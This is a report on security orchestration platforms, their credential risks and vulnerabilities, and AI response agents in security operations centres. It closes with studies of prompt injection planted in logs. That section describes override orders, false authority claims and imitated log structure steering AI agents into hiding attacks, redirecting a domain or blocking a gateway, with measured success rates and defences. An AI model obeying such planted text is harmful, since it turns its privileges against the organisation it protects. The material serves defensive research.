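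The Treasury was the victim of the breach as well as the accuser, and its announcements contain no technical evidence. Microsoft research published in March 2025 gives the accusation some independent support. Microsoft found that since late 2024 Silk Typhoon had been stealing API keys from companies that manage privileged access, cloud applications or cloud data, and using them to get into the systems of those companies' customers. The group reset default administrator accounts with the keys, created more users and cleared the logs of its own actions.

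Microsoft doesn't name BeyondTrust, but the timing and the password resets are consistent with that breach. Most of the victims it describes were in state and local government or the IT industry, so its account probably covers other thefts as well. If so, the group had repeatedly stolen a supplier's key to reach many of that supplier's customers.

### How a SOAR platform stores its credentials

BeyondTrust's key opened one kind of service, whereas a SOAR platform holds credentials for every product it controls.

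Splunk SOAR connects to other products through apps and assets. An app is the code that communicates with a certain product, such as a firewall, and an asset is one configured copy of the app, with the details of the customer's own firewall. Splunk warns in its documentation that a running app has full access to the server's operating system, with no security restrictions, so anyone who can install an app can do almost anything on the server.

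The platform stores the assets' passwords and keys encrypted in its database. In *How can I encrypt the keystore partition of my Splunk Phantom deployment*, a Splunk employee, mconverse_splun, explains that the platform has to decrypt them before use and keeps the decryption keys in a separate part of its own disk. (Phantom is the product's old name.) Encryption protects the passwords if a thief copies only the database, but it does little against someone who controls the running server, which has both the encrypted passwords and the decryption keys.

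A customer can also encrypt the part of the disk that holds the keys, but an administrator may then have to type a password each time the server starts. If the server restarted overnight, the organisation could have no automated response until someone entered the password.

*Manage credentials*, part of Palo Alto Networks' manual for its Cortex XSOAR platform, explains that customers can save a login once and reuse it for many systems, for example when multiple endpoints have the same administrator password. This is convenient, but an attacker who steals that entry can log in to all of those endpoints.

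The usual remedy is a password vault, a separate product that stores credentials and releases them on request. Splunk's *Manage your organization's credentials with a password vault* describes how an administrator enters a credential's location in the vault instead of the credential itself. With a vault, XSOAR fetches a credential when an integration needs it and doesn't store it, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Configure an external credentials vault*.

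A vault lets the organisation change a stolen password in one place, and it can keep its own record of requests. It is less useful once an intruder controls the SOAR server, because the server must have permission to request the credentials and the intruder can then request them too.

### Why the server is worth more than any one tool

An intruder who compromises the SOAR server gains access to every connected product, whereas a stolen firewall key only lets them change the firewall. Access to several products together can also be more useful to an intruder than access to each one separately.

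Splunk's connectors include one that resets passwords in Microsoft's cloud directory and one that enables or revokes RSA SecurID tokens, the devices that generate one-time login codes. Many companies keep passwords and tokens in separate systems so that an attacker who breaks into one still can't sign in. A SOAR server connected to both undoes that separation. Other connectors can modify accounts in Active Directory or fetch certificates together with their private keys. If the platform's account can reset an administrator's password, the server is Tier 0, even if few people think of it that way.

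Security researchers had thought about this danger for some time. In the conference talk *The Curious Case Of The Rogue SOAR*, Furtado and Kumar (2023) began with a thought experiment about an attacker who uses a SOAR tool to move from one system to others, then discussed a vulnerability.

### The access each flaw required

Most of the flaws that Splunk and Google have disclosed since January 2025 required the attacker to already have a login. The main ones appear below, roughly from least to most access required.

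| Access needed first | Product and flaw | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| No login, only a way to send requests to the server | Splunk SOAR, CVE-2026-76356 | Run any code on the server |
| No login, but a position on the network between the server and a CyberArk vault | Splunk SOAR, CVE-2026-76362 | Read or change the data they exchange |
| A login with no role | Splunk SOAR, CVE-2026-76357 | Run code |
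| A low-privileged login | Google SecOps SOAR, CVE-2026-15587 | Become a system-level administrator |
| The default Basic role | Google SecOps SOAR, the impersonation chain | Become a full administrator |
| A low-privileged login, plus some action by another user | Splunk App for SOAR, CVE-2025-22621 | Use a right meant for administrators |
| Permission to edit, create or run playbooks | Splunk's Nmap Scanner connector, CVE-2026-76372 | Run commands on a machine it scans |
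| Access to the job scheduler | Google Security Operations, the token leak | Take over a powerful service account |
| Permission to upload ZIP files | Google SecOps SOAR, CVE-2025-9918 | Run code on the server |
| The role for writing custom integrations | Google SecOps SOAR, CVE-2025-13428 | Run code on the server |

Requiring a login offers limited protection. Octo Tempest obtained logins over the phone, and even a junior analyst's account could have been enough to exploit several of these flaws.

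### Splunk's advice, and what an update could not undo

The flaw in the Splunk App for SOAR, which connects Splunk's data platform to its SOAR product, came from Splunk's documentation. Splunk (2025) disclosed in January 2025 that the documentation had recommended adding admin_all_objects, which the company counts among its high-privileged capabilities, to the role that the app's users hold. A user without an administrator role could therefore have gained access meant only for administrators.

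Splunk rated the flaw 6.4 out of 10, a medium score, partly because it would have been complicated to exploit. Customers who had never changed the role only had to install the new version. Those who had changed it, as Splunk had advised, first had to remove the capability or delete the role by hand. Kaseya's instructions on antivirus exemptions had similarly left the customers who followed them more exposed.

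### Splunk's releases of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, Splunk (2026) disclosed 15 flaws in its SOAR platform, and version 8.6.0 fixes them. Attackers could exploit only two of the flaws without logging in.

The more serious flaw, scored 8.1, was in the Automation Broker component. It relied on a line written by the sender to confirm that a request came from the server itself, so an outsider could enter the server's address there and then run code. Splunk says a successful attack could expose all relevant data, which presumably includes the stored credentials.

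The other flaw was in the link to CyberArk's password vault. When one program connects to another, it normally checks a digital certificate to confirm that it has reached the right one. Splunk SOAR did not check the vault's certificate by default, so someone able to intercept the traffic could have read or altered credentials on their way to the platform. The attacker would need a foothold on the right part of the network, which is hard to get. The customers at risk were those who had adopted a vault to make their credentials safer. Existing customers must also turn on the certificate check themselves after updating.

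A third flaw let anyone with an account run code, even if the account had no assigned role. Splunk rated the possible loss of confidential data as low, so the code probably ran with limited rights. Another flaw let any account holder recover other users' session tokens and act as those users. Three more let an "Automation Engineer" send commands to the platform's database, which holds the encrypted credentials.

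### A scan labelled read-only

The same day, Splunk (2026) disclosed 16 flaws in 14 connectors. The highest-scoring flaw, at 6.6, was in the connector for Nmap, a program that scans networks for machines and the services they run.

Splunk SOAR's Safe Mode is meant to limit a playbook to actions that only read information. It relies on each connector's list of read-only actions, and the Nmap connector included its network scan in that list. A simple scan is read-only, but the action also accepted scripts, and some Nmap scripts can run commands on the scanned machine or change it in other ways. The connector for FireAMP, an endpoint security product, had a similar but smaller flaw, as it listed adding an entry to a file list as read-only.

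An attacker needed permission to edit, create or run playbooks, which already gives considerable power. The larger problem is for organisations that base approval rules on how actions are labelled. They may let read-only actions run without approval and require a person to approve everything else, but this works only if connector developers label the actions correctly.

Most of the other flaws exposed secrets. Eleven connectors displayed sensitive values in plain text, including AWS credentials, temporary passwords and private key passwords. The Active Directory connector could write credentials to a debug log that stayed on disk. It also let a user with permission to run actions redirect a change from one account to another. Each flaw is modest, but they undermine the encryption described above, because an attacker who finds a secret in a log file doesn't need to decrypt the stored copy.

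Customers need version 8.6.0 of the platform before they can install the fix for 12 of the 14 connectors. Until they upgrade, Splunk suggests turning off the affected connectors, which stops everything the platform does through them. Turning off the Active Directory connector could leave a security team unable to disable a stolen account automatically.

### Google SecOps SOAR

Google hosts its SOAR product in the cloud and updates it for all customers, so customers did not have to install fixes for any of the flaws below.

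Two of them let a user run code on the server. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe one from September 2025, in which a user with permission to upload ZIP files could make the server overwrite its own program files. The other, CVE-2025-13428, followed in December and let a user with the role for writing custom integrations upload a Python package with a malicious setup file, which the server ran during installation. People with this role already write code for the platform, so the flaw gave them less new power than a similar one would give an ordinary analyst.

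CVE-2026-15587 was worse because any low-privileged login was enough to exploit it. The platform's components identify themselves to each other with an internal authentication header, a line at the top of a message. A user could forge this header and gain system-level administrative access. NVD's *CVE-2026-15587 Detail* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database, gives Google's severity score as 9.4 and classes the flaw as a failure to check where a message came from. Splunk's Automation Broker had much the same flaw. The two scores are not directly comparable because Google used a newer version of the scale.

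The database published the record on 5 August, and Google's own bulletin is dated 16 September. Customers didn't have to patch anything because updates were automatic, but a customer who wanted to search old logs for signs of misuse would have had to notice the database record or wait six weeks for Google's bulletin.

### From a basic analyst to full administrator

In January 2026, a security researcher published an attack chain in Google SecOps SOAR that relied more on service accounts' permissions than on any single programming error. It began with the platform's default Basic role, which lets an analyst run individual response actions by hand.

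Some of these actions could make the server reveal a temporary access token for the service account it used to run customers' integrations. On its own, this account seemed to have little power over the platform, but it had permission to impersonate any other service account in the Google Cloud project that contained the customer's SIEM.

One of the accounts in that project signed the digital passes that the SOAR platform used to identify users. By impersonating that account, the analyst could sign a pass that named an administrator, without needing any administrator's password. The platform would accept the pass because the signature was genuine.

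The researcher had found the chain at a bug-hunting event Google held in 2025. Someone else had reported the first part months earlier, but Google had concluded that it had no impact and paid no reward. Other participants reported related problems, which Google initially treated as informational. After receiving the complete chain, Google rewarded everyone involved, including the first reporter, and removed the project-wide right.

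Google's first judgement was understandable. A reviewer who looks at one excessive right and sees no direct way to misuse it may well rate it as merely untidy. Splunk also scores each flaw separately, but an attacker can combine them.

In *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Google Security Operations SIEM Tenant Service Account* (2025), the security company Tenable reports that a user with access to the job scheduler in Google Security Operations could make a scheduled job connect to an outside server. The job then sent that server the token of the SIEM's service account, which had extensive permissions across the customer's cloud project. An attacker could have used the token to read or alter the SIEM's data, including the logs that investigators would later rely on. Tenable reported the problem on 20 June 2025, and Google marked it as fixed on 2 October.

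A service account can also weaken the separation between customers. Until September 2023, many customers of Google's security service gave a single Google service account permission to read their stored data. A customer who knew the address of another's data could therefore have configured the service to collect it. Google Cloud found no sign that anyone had done so, and gave each customer a separate account.

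### No confirmed SOAR intrusion in public reports

No confirmed intrusion through a SOAR platform has turned up in public reports. In August 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15587* (2026) showed that CISA had not added Google's most serious flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15623* (2026) records exploitation as "none" for another flaw that Google fixed in the same version.

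This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. CISA's list covers flaws, so an intrusion in which someone signed in to a SOAR platform with a stolen password would not be on it. The victim might not notice the intrusion either, since a playbook that disables accounts at night looks like normal automation. Google's bulletin on the shared account stated that the company had looked for past exploitation and found none. Its bulletins on the three SOAR flaws don't mention past exploitation.

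Attackers may also have had little need for SOAR platforms. An EDR console or Intune gives direct control of thousands of machines, and more organisations probably have one of these than a SOAR platform. Attackers have already exploited stored credentials in the BeyondTrust breach and in the 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, a chatbot service, but there is no public case in which a SOAR server held the credentials.

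### BeyondTrust's servers in February 2026

Attackers have exploited flaws in other security consoles. They targeted BeyondTrust's products again in February 2026, this time through servers that customers ran themselves.

The flaw, CVE-2026-1731, affected Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access, a related product that controls access to sensitive systems. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting BeyondTrust* (2026), an attacker could run operating-system commands on the server without logging in, with the rights of the account that ran the site. The researchers who found the flaw estimated that about 8,500 Remote Support servers were open to the internet and possibly vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability in remote access tools (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026). The researchers withheld the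 technical details to give customers time to update, because exploitation was "straightforward".

Customers had only a few days between the advisory and the first reported attacks. BeyondTrust issued its advisory on 6 February, and Rapid7 (2026) published a full technical analysis on 10 February. SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Attacks* reports that attacks began within 24 hours after a working demonstration was released that day. CISA added the flaw to its list on 13 February, and ransomware gangs were exploiting the flaw by 20 February.

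Publishing a demonstration helps defenders test their servers, but here it also seems to have helped attackers, who might otherwise have needed longer to work out the flaw from the fix. Rapid7 cited earlier targeted attacks on BeyondTrust's products as a reason to act immediately. Customers who updated their servers within four days of the advisory did so before the reported attacks. In the 2024 theft, customers of the cloud version could not protect themselves this way, because BeyondTrust was responsible for protecting the stolen key.

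## What AI response agents may do, and the theft of Drift's tokens in 2025

In August 2025, an intruder used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to copy records from companies' Salesforce accounts. The theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Like a SOAR server, Drift stored credentials for many other systems, although it was not a security tool. AI agents in a SOC also need credentials, and the damage a thief could do with stolen credentials depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

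### What Microsoft's agents may do

Microsoft sells its security agents under the name Security Copilot. One of them, the Security Alert Triage Agent, starts automatically when a supported alert appears in Defender and decides whether the threat is real. According to Microsoft, it closes alerts that it judges to be false alarms and leaves real threats open for an analyst. The agent needs permission to read security data, manage alerts and, for phishing reports, read the contents of emails. These permissions don't let it isolate a machine, disable an account or delete a file.

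Even permission to close alerts could help an intruder. Octo Tempest cleared alerts in its victims' EDR consoles by hand, but an agent that wrongly judged an alert harmless would close it for the intruder. The types of alert the agent handles, some still in preview, include signs that someone has disabled security tools or tampered with logs. The agent records its reasons for each verdict, so an analyst could find the mistake, but only by checking alerts the agent had already closed.

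Analysts can also teach the agent by correcting its verdict on a reported email and saving the correction as a lesson, which the agent then uses as evidence when it judges similar emails. Anyone whose permissions at least match the agent's may do this, so an intruder with an analyst's stolen account could try to teach the agent that a certain kind of phishing email is harmless. This would be less reliable than Octo Tempest's entry on the allow list, because a lesson only influences the verdict. Microsoft also checks whether a lesson is relevant and whether it conflicts with earlier ones, and a security administrator can reject it.

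Another agent, the Conditional Access Optimization Agent, looks for new users and applications that a company's sign-in rules don't cover and recommends changes. As Microsoft described it in June 2025, staff apply the changes with a single click, so a person approves each one. But someone who has approved dozens of sensible changes may stop reading them. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that approvals people click through passively may create only the illusion of oversight.

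Other companies can also build agents for Security Copilot. If such an agent uses data from Intune, Entra or Defender, a Global Administrator must first approve its permissions, according to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*. Less senior staff can then finish the setup, including the agent's identity and the event that starts it. The Global Administrator approves the agent's permissions in general, which gives much less protection than approving each action.

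### Whose account an agent uses

An agent can act under its own identity, a person's account, or a service account shared with other programs. If it has its own identity, the security team can see in the logs which actions it took and can revoke its access without locking anyone else out. A person's account lets the agent do everything that person may do, whether or not the work requires it.

Microsoft recommends giving the triage agent an Entra Agent ID, a type of identity made for AI agents. A customer can instead connect an existing user account, and the agent then inherits all of that account's rights. Microsoft advises these customers to create a dedicated account, in effect another service account, with as few rights as possible. It also suggests a distant expiry date, because the agent stops working when its sign-in expires.

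Patel (2025) writes in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* that many agents in SOCs do run on service accounts. Patel adds that security teams often give an agent broad rights for a trial, such as access to all logs and cases, and rarely reduce them when the trial becomes permanent. In Patel's example, an agent at an unnamed financial company queried payroll data while investigating a phishing email. Patel gives no source for the story and no figures, so the account is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it fits what Evans reported about service accounts in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand also warn about agents with overly broad access.

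### Five playbooks and one agent

A playbook needs only the rights for its own steps. An agent that replaces five playbooks needs the combined rights of all five, because it may choose any of their steps depending on what it finds.

Suppose a company gives each of its playbooks its own account. The account for infected laptops cannot access servers, and the one for stolen logins cannot act on administrators' accounts.

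| Playbook | Rights of its account | What an attacker could do with that account |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | Read and delete messages in all mailboxes | Read staff email and delete warnings |
| Stolen login | Disable employees' accounts and reset their passwords | Lock employees out, or sign in as them where a password is enough |
| Infected laptop | Isolate laptops and run scripts on them | Run malware on every laptop |
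| Malicious website | Edit the firewall's block list | Unblock the attacker's own server |
| Lost device | Wipe enrolled phones and laptops | Erase them all |

An attacker who steals one of these accounts gets the rights in one row, and would have to steal five accounts to get them all. The agent's account has the rights in all five rows, and they are more useful in combination. With it, the attacker could reset the finance director's password, delete the email announcing the reset, copy files with a script on the director's laptop, unblock the server that will receive them, and wipe the laptop afterwards.

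Suppose each account has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The company then loses an average of 0.1 sets of rights a year, whether it uses five separate accounts (5 accounts × 2% × 1 set) or the agent (1 account × 2% × 5 sets). Thefts are more frequent with separate accounts, because the chance of losing at least one is about 9.6%, compared with 2% for the agent. But the chance that a thief gets both the email rights and the password rights is only 0.04% with separate accounts (2% × 2%), compared with 2% with the agent. An attack that needs both is therefore 50 times more likely to be possible with the agent.

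An agent adds the most danger in organisations that have carefully limited each playbook's rights, and less where one playbook is already too powerful. If the playbook account for infected laptops could also run scripts on domain controllers, for example, it would be a Tier 0 account, and an attacker who stole it could obtain the other playbooks' rights without stealing another account.

An attacker who deceives the program instead of stealing its account also gains more if the program is an agent rather than a playbook. The lost-device playbook wipes one device for each report it receives, so a false report would wipe only one phone, while a deceived agent might wipe all of the company's phones.

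The people who supervise the agent may need broad rights too. Microsoft advises customers to give the staff who monitor its triage agent permissions equal to or higher than the agent's. That is a modest requirement for an agent that reads data and closes alerts, but if an agent had all five sets of rights, several employees' accounts would need the same combined power, and intruders can steal such accounts with a phone call to the help desk.

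### The SOAR server and short-lived rights

A SOAR server already stores the credentials for every playbook, so an attacker who breaks into it can take all five accounts at once and gain their combined rights. This undermines the assumption that thefts are independent. The agent doesn't increase the most an attacker can gain, but it offers another way to gain it. Taking over a SOAR server usually requires a login or a software flaw, whereas indirect prompt injection may require only an email that the agent will read.

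A company could avoid giving the agent those credentials by allowing it only to start existing playbooks. The agent would choose a playbook and a target, and the playbook would carry out the steps using its own account. An attacker who deceived the agent could still make it wipe one phone after another, but could not make it run a script that wasn't in a playbook. The company would lose some of the flexibility it bought the agent for, since the agent could respond only in ways somebody had planned.

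Another objection is that agents can receive rights for a single task and lose them afterwards. Suppose the company loses four phones a month and gives the agent the right to wipe devices for five minutes each time. The agent has that right for 20 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month, or less than 0.05% of the time. A thief who stole its credentials at a random moment would almost certainly be unable to wipe anything.

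It is hard to decide when to grant the rights. If the agent can choose which rights to request, an attacker can trick it into requesting those needed for an attack. A separate program could instead grant rights according to the type of alert, so that a phishing report never gave the agent the right to wipe a laptop. But a real intrusion may begin with a phishing email, continue with a stolen login and end on an infected laptop, so a single investigation can legitimately require three of the five sets of rights.

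Some products also don't support short-lived rights for agents. Microsoft says that a user account connected to its triage agent won't work with Privileged Identity Management, its service for granting temporary rights, because the service doesn't support long-running background work. The Frontier Model Forum lists task-by-task permissions among its open research questions and notes that they would make agents less convenient for recurring tasks, which would include sorting alerts.

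### Tokens stolen from Drift

Salesloft, which owns Drift, sells software to sales teams. Drift connected to its customers' other systems with OAuth tokens, which let one program use data in another without a password. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers.

The intruder began with Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service where programmers store code. Mandiant, which Google owns, investigated and found that the intruder had access from March to June 2025. During that time they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated tasks, The Hacker News (2025) reported. They then entered Drift's AWS account and took the tokens for its customers' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. When Salesloft published these findings, it did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account, CyberScoop reported.

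*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) describes how the intruder used the tokens between 8 and 18 August. The intruder first counted the records in each Salesforce account, then exported them in large numbers. The records covered customers, possible sales, support cases, and users' names, email addresses and phone numbers. The intruder then searched this data for passwords, AWS keys and Snowflake tokens. Google's researchers think the main purpose was to find such credentials. Support cases were probably a good place to look, because people sometimes include a password when they ask for help.

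Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025), but only 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft’s GitHub in March* lists the security companies Zscaler, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks among the victims. It also lists Google, but Google says it was never a Drift customer.

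The theft from Drift may have affected more than 40 times as many customers as the BeyondTrust breach, which involved 17. However, Drift's tokens gave narrower rights, allowing access to business records and some email, whereas the intruders at the Treasury could operate employees' computers.

Narrow rights also limited the damage within a company. On 9 August the intruder used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to a company's other accounts.

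Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use of a stolen one. These included refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Giving an agent short-lived rights would therefore give little protection if the same server also stored a long-lived credential that could renew them.

The intruder took the chat agent's tokens from storage, as the intruders in the BeyondTrust case took an API key. No public account suggests that anyone tricked the agent or exploited any other weakness of language models.

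### How quickly attackers move

Despite these risks, defenders have a good reason to let software respond without waiting for a person: intruders can spread within minutes. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. Among the criminal intrusions it observed in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. The company says attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In another intrusion, attackers began copying data within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

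If an alert appeared as soon as the intruder got in, and an analyst opened it after ten minutes and spent another ten checking it, the analyst would have nine minutes left in the average case and would be far too late in the fastest. CrowdStrike sells products for rapid response and has an interest in alarming figures, but even if its average were twice as long, a SOC with nobody on duty at night would respond too late.

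These figures support automation of any kind, since a playbook can isolate a laptop as quickly as an agent can. An agent is more useful when no simple condition distinguishes an attack from ordinary work. In those cases, a playbook must wait for a person or risk isolating the wrong machine, while an agent can compare several kinds of evidence first.

AI is also likely to increase the number of capable attackers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a British government test in which AI models attacked a simulated company network without human help. The institute had deliberately left no way in, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

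In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a smaller, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. The newer network took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in all 12 runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, a price at which $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

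The result is stronger evidence that skilled attacks are becoming cheap than that they are becoming fast. A security team that noticed the intrusion would have had hours to respond. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team, so the test could not measure how well the model would do against one. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and the institute had turned off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using it this way.

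Criminals can benefit from AI without using the strongest models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Many of the attackers combined cheap open models with hacking frameworks made for security testing. The framework getting the most attention was ARTEX, which Storm-0940 used in its campaign against Microsoft 365 customers. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Ordinary measures such as installing updates would therefore still help, but organisations have less time to take them.

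### Deciding which actions to delegate

The NCSC is developing defensive agents as part of a planned national system. According to Computer Weekly, these agents may find weaknesses and defend against them, not necessarily with human intervention. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that such defence could not yet be relied on, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

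Chismon argues that attackers can delegate more easily than defenders. An attacker's program can detect whether it has succeeded, for instance when its malware connects to the attacker's server, but a defender often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack may also do the attacker little harm, while a mistaken defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, and suggests starting with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports. In its framework, the NCSC judges automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

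In the example of the five playbooks, reversibility and the need for speed divide the actions in much the same way. Isolating one laptop is urgent when an intruder may reach the next machine within minutes, and an analyst can quickly undo it if it was a mistake. Wiping a device is irreversible, and wiping a lost phone can usually wait for a second person's approval. The company could therefore let the agent isolate laptops but not give its role the right to wipe devices.

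The playbook for stolen logins combines the right to disable an account with the right to reset its password. Disabling an account stops an intruder quickly, and staff can restore it later. Resetting the password, however, could let an attacker who controls the agent sign in as the employee. The company could let the agent disable accounts but leave password resets to the help desk, which would first confirm the employee's identity.

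## AI agents steered by text in logs: four studies of 2026

A company that lets an AI agent isolate laptops or disable accounts has to consider who can influence the agent's decisions. Experiments published in 2026 show that outsiders can sometimes do this without a login by sending text that ends up in a log the agent reads. In the best-known demonstration, a firewall blocked all the attackers' requests, but an AI agent that reviewed them then redirected a web domain to the attackers.

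### Why logs suit prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection works only if the planted text reaches the model. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page or document has to wait for someone's AI system to open it. Logs are more convenient for the attacker because security software records hostile traffic on purpose.

Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) that an attacker can put text in the requested web address, the data sent with a request and the domain names a machine looks up, as well as in user names and user-agent strings. The attacker needs no account and no access to the logging system, and a single request can contain both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

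A firewall that blocks a request usually logs it, because the security team may want to know who tried what. The log can include the attacker's text word for word. Text from a blocked request may be more likely to reach an agent than text from an ordinary one, since SOC staff ask about blocked attacks more often than about normal visits.

Ordinary programs also log outsiders' text. Shah (2026) notes in *LogJack* that when a user's input makes an application fail, the error message typically includes that input. The security vendor PointGuard AI reports that OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, copied two lines of incoming connection requests into its logs, where an AI agent might later have read them while looking for a fault. OpenClaw's developers fixed this by having the program clean or shorten the values before logging them.

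A conventional SIEM compares such text with its rules and cannot follow an instruction written in English. The risk arises when a language model reads the log. The security company LevelBlue built proofs of concept for three services in which an AI agent read log files from a database, much as it might in a SOC. In one, the agent summarised a web server's logs.

### Hiding an attack from an AI analyst

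Pandey and Bhujang measured how often text planted in logs could make a model overlook an attack. They tested gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. For each test they generated 200 artificial logs, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing and attempts to tamper with a database. They added text to one field of each malicious log and left the other 80 unchanged. The model then had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response.

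The planted text took four forms. Some of it was a direct order to disregard earlier instructions. Some falsely claimed that someone in authority, such as a SOC manager, had already approved the activity. Some imitated the structure of a log, so that the entry seemed to end and be followed by a finished verdict. The rest was made to look like encoded data.

The researchers ran each test with no defence and with each of three defences. The first put labels around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third used the labels without the filter, but also restricted the model's answer to a fixed form, such as one of three permitted verdicts. The four kinds of text, four set-ups and three tasks made 48 combinations, which were tested on 9,600 logs in all.

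Fixed answers had the best average result. The table shows how often each kind of text succeeded on the malicious logs, with no defence and with fixed answers.

| Planted text | Labelling the log | Summarising it | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 0% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 9% / 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% / 33% | 49% / 24% | 34% / 20% |
| Imitated log structure | 17% / 16% | 96% / 38% | 39% / 10% |
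| Text posing as encoded data | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The direct order, probably the kind of injection most people would think of first, never changed a label. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because AI companies train their models to resist that well-known phrase. A false claim of authority hid 82 of 120 attacks from the undefended model.

Without defenses, imitated structure spoiled 96% of the summaries. The model usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, and rarely called it harmless outright. Searching the summaries only for the word "benign" would therefore have missed nearly all of these failures.

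Across all tasks and kinds of text, fixed answers reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average understates the problem, because two of the four kinds almost never worked and an attacker would soon stop using them. For the other two, false authority and imitated structure, the average fell from just over 50% to just under 24%.

No defence was best in every test. When the model labelled logs, the field labels alone let 15% of the false claims of authority through, but adding fixed answers raised this to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has only a few answers to choose from, its deference to the false authority makes it choose "benign" more often. When the model wrote summaries, the filter let 27% of the attacks that imitated structure through, compared with 38% for fixed answers. The researchers did not test the filter and fixed answers together,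 which might have worked better than either alone.

The researchers also wrote a simulator, calibrated to earlier research, to predict how a model would respond. It predicted that the direct order would succeed 92% of the time against the undefended labelling task, but the real rate was zero. Findings about prompt injection, including this study's, evidently go out of date quickly. The study covers one old model and artificial logs, and the attackers could not adjust their text after seeing the model's responses.

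A small project found a lower attack success rate with other models. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs in which a planted log entry targeted an AI summariser for a SOC. The attack succeeded in 362 runs (16.1%). The runs covered five open models and nine test conditions, so the rate isn't directly comparable with Pandey and Bhujang's.

The model in Pandey and Bhujang's study had no tools and could only write text. A wrong label can still do harm if software acts on it, as Microsoft's triage agent does when it closes alerts. Neither study tested Microsoft's product.

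### Actuator hijacking

In a 2026 paper, Nguyen argues that the danger is greater when a model's decision goes straight to a firewall or an endpoint agent. Nguyen calls the attack actuator hijacking, after the engineering term for the part of a machine that produces movement. Text in a log leads an automated SOC to use its own privileges for a harmful action, which makes the SOC a confused deputy. The attacker has no access to the SOC and only needs to cause activity on a monitored computer, as almost any attack does.

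Nguyen tested this on a working detection and response system in which a language model read logs and changed firewall rules without human approval. In 3 of 8 scenarios, the undefended system took a harmful action. In one of them, it blocked the gateway that connects the network's other machines to the internet, so an outsider could have caused an outage without breaking into anything.

The paper divides such attacks into five categories, including suppressing a detection, turning the SOC's enforcement against its own network and falsifying the record of an incident. The eight scenarios cover four categories, so at least one was not tested.

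Nguyen's defence restricts where the arguments of a privileged action, such as the address to block or the machine to isolate, may come from. Every argument must come from a trusted field, which ordinary software has extracted from the log and marked with its origin. The system rejects an argument that comes only from the model's free-text reasoning, because the attacker's text may have influenced that reasoning.

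Suppose an attacker tries to log in and, instead of a user name, types a claim that the attack is coming from the company's gateway. An undefended agent that acts on the claim orders the firewall to block the gateway. With the defence, the system checks the trusted field that records where the connection came from. It finds the attacker's address there, not the gateway's, so it rejects the order, even though the model may still be wrong about the attack.

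With the full defence, none of the eight scenarios led to a harmful action, compared with a rate of 37.5% without it. The test was small, so chance could account for a good part of the improvement. A defence that failed with probability 31% in each scenario would still have about a 5% chance of no failures in eight (0.69⁸). The result therefore rules out only failure rates above about 31%, with 95% confidence (a one-sided bound).

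Even this bound holds only if the eight scenarios resemble the attacks a real SOC would face. Nguyen acknowledges that the study covers only one model and one installation. The defence's design is a better reason for confidence than the count, because an address that appears only in planted text should fail the check however persuasive the text is.

However, the check works only if the trusted fields are accurate. A sender can forge the source address in some kinds of network traffic, so an attacker might be able to put the wrong address in a trusted field. Checking arguments also can't help when the planted text leads the model to do nothing, since there is then no order to inspect.

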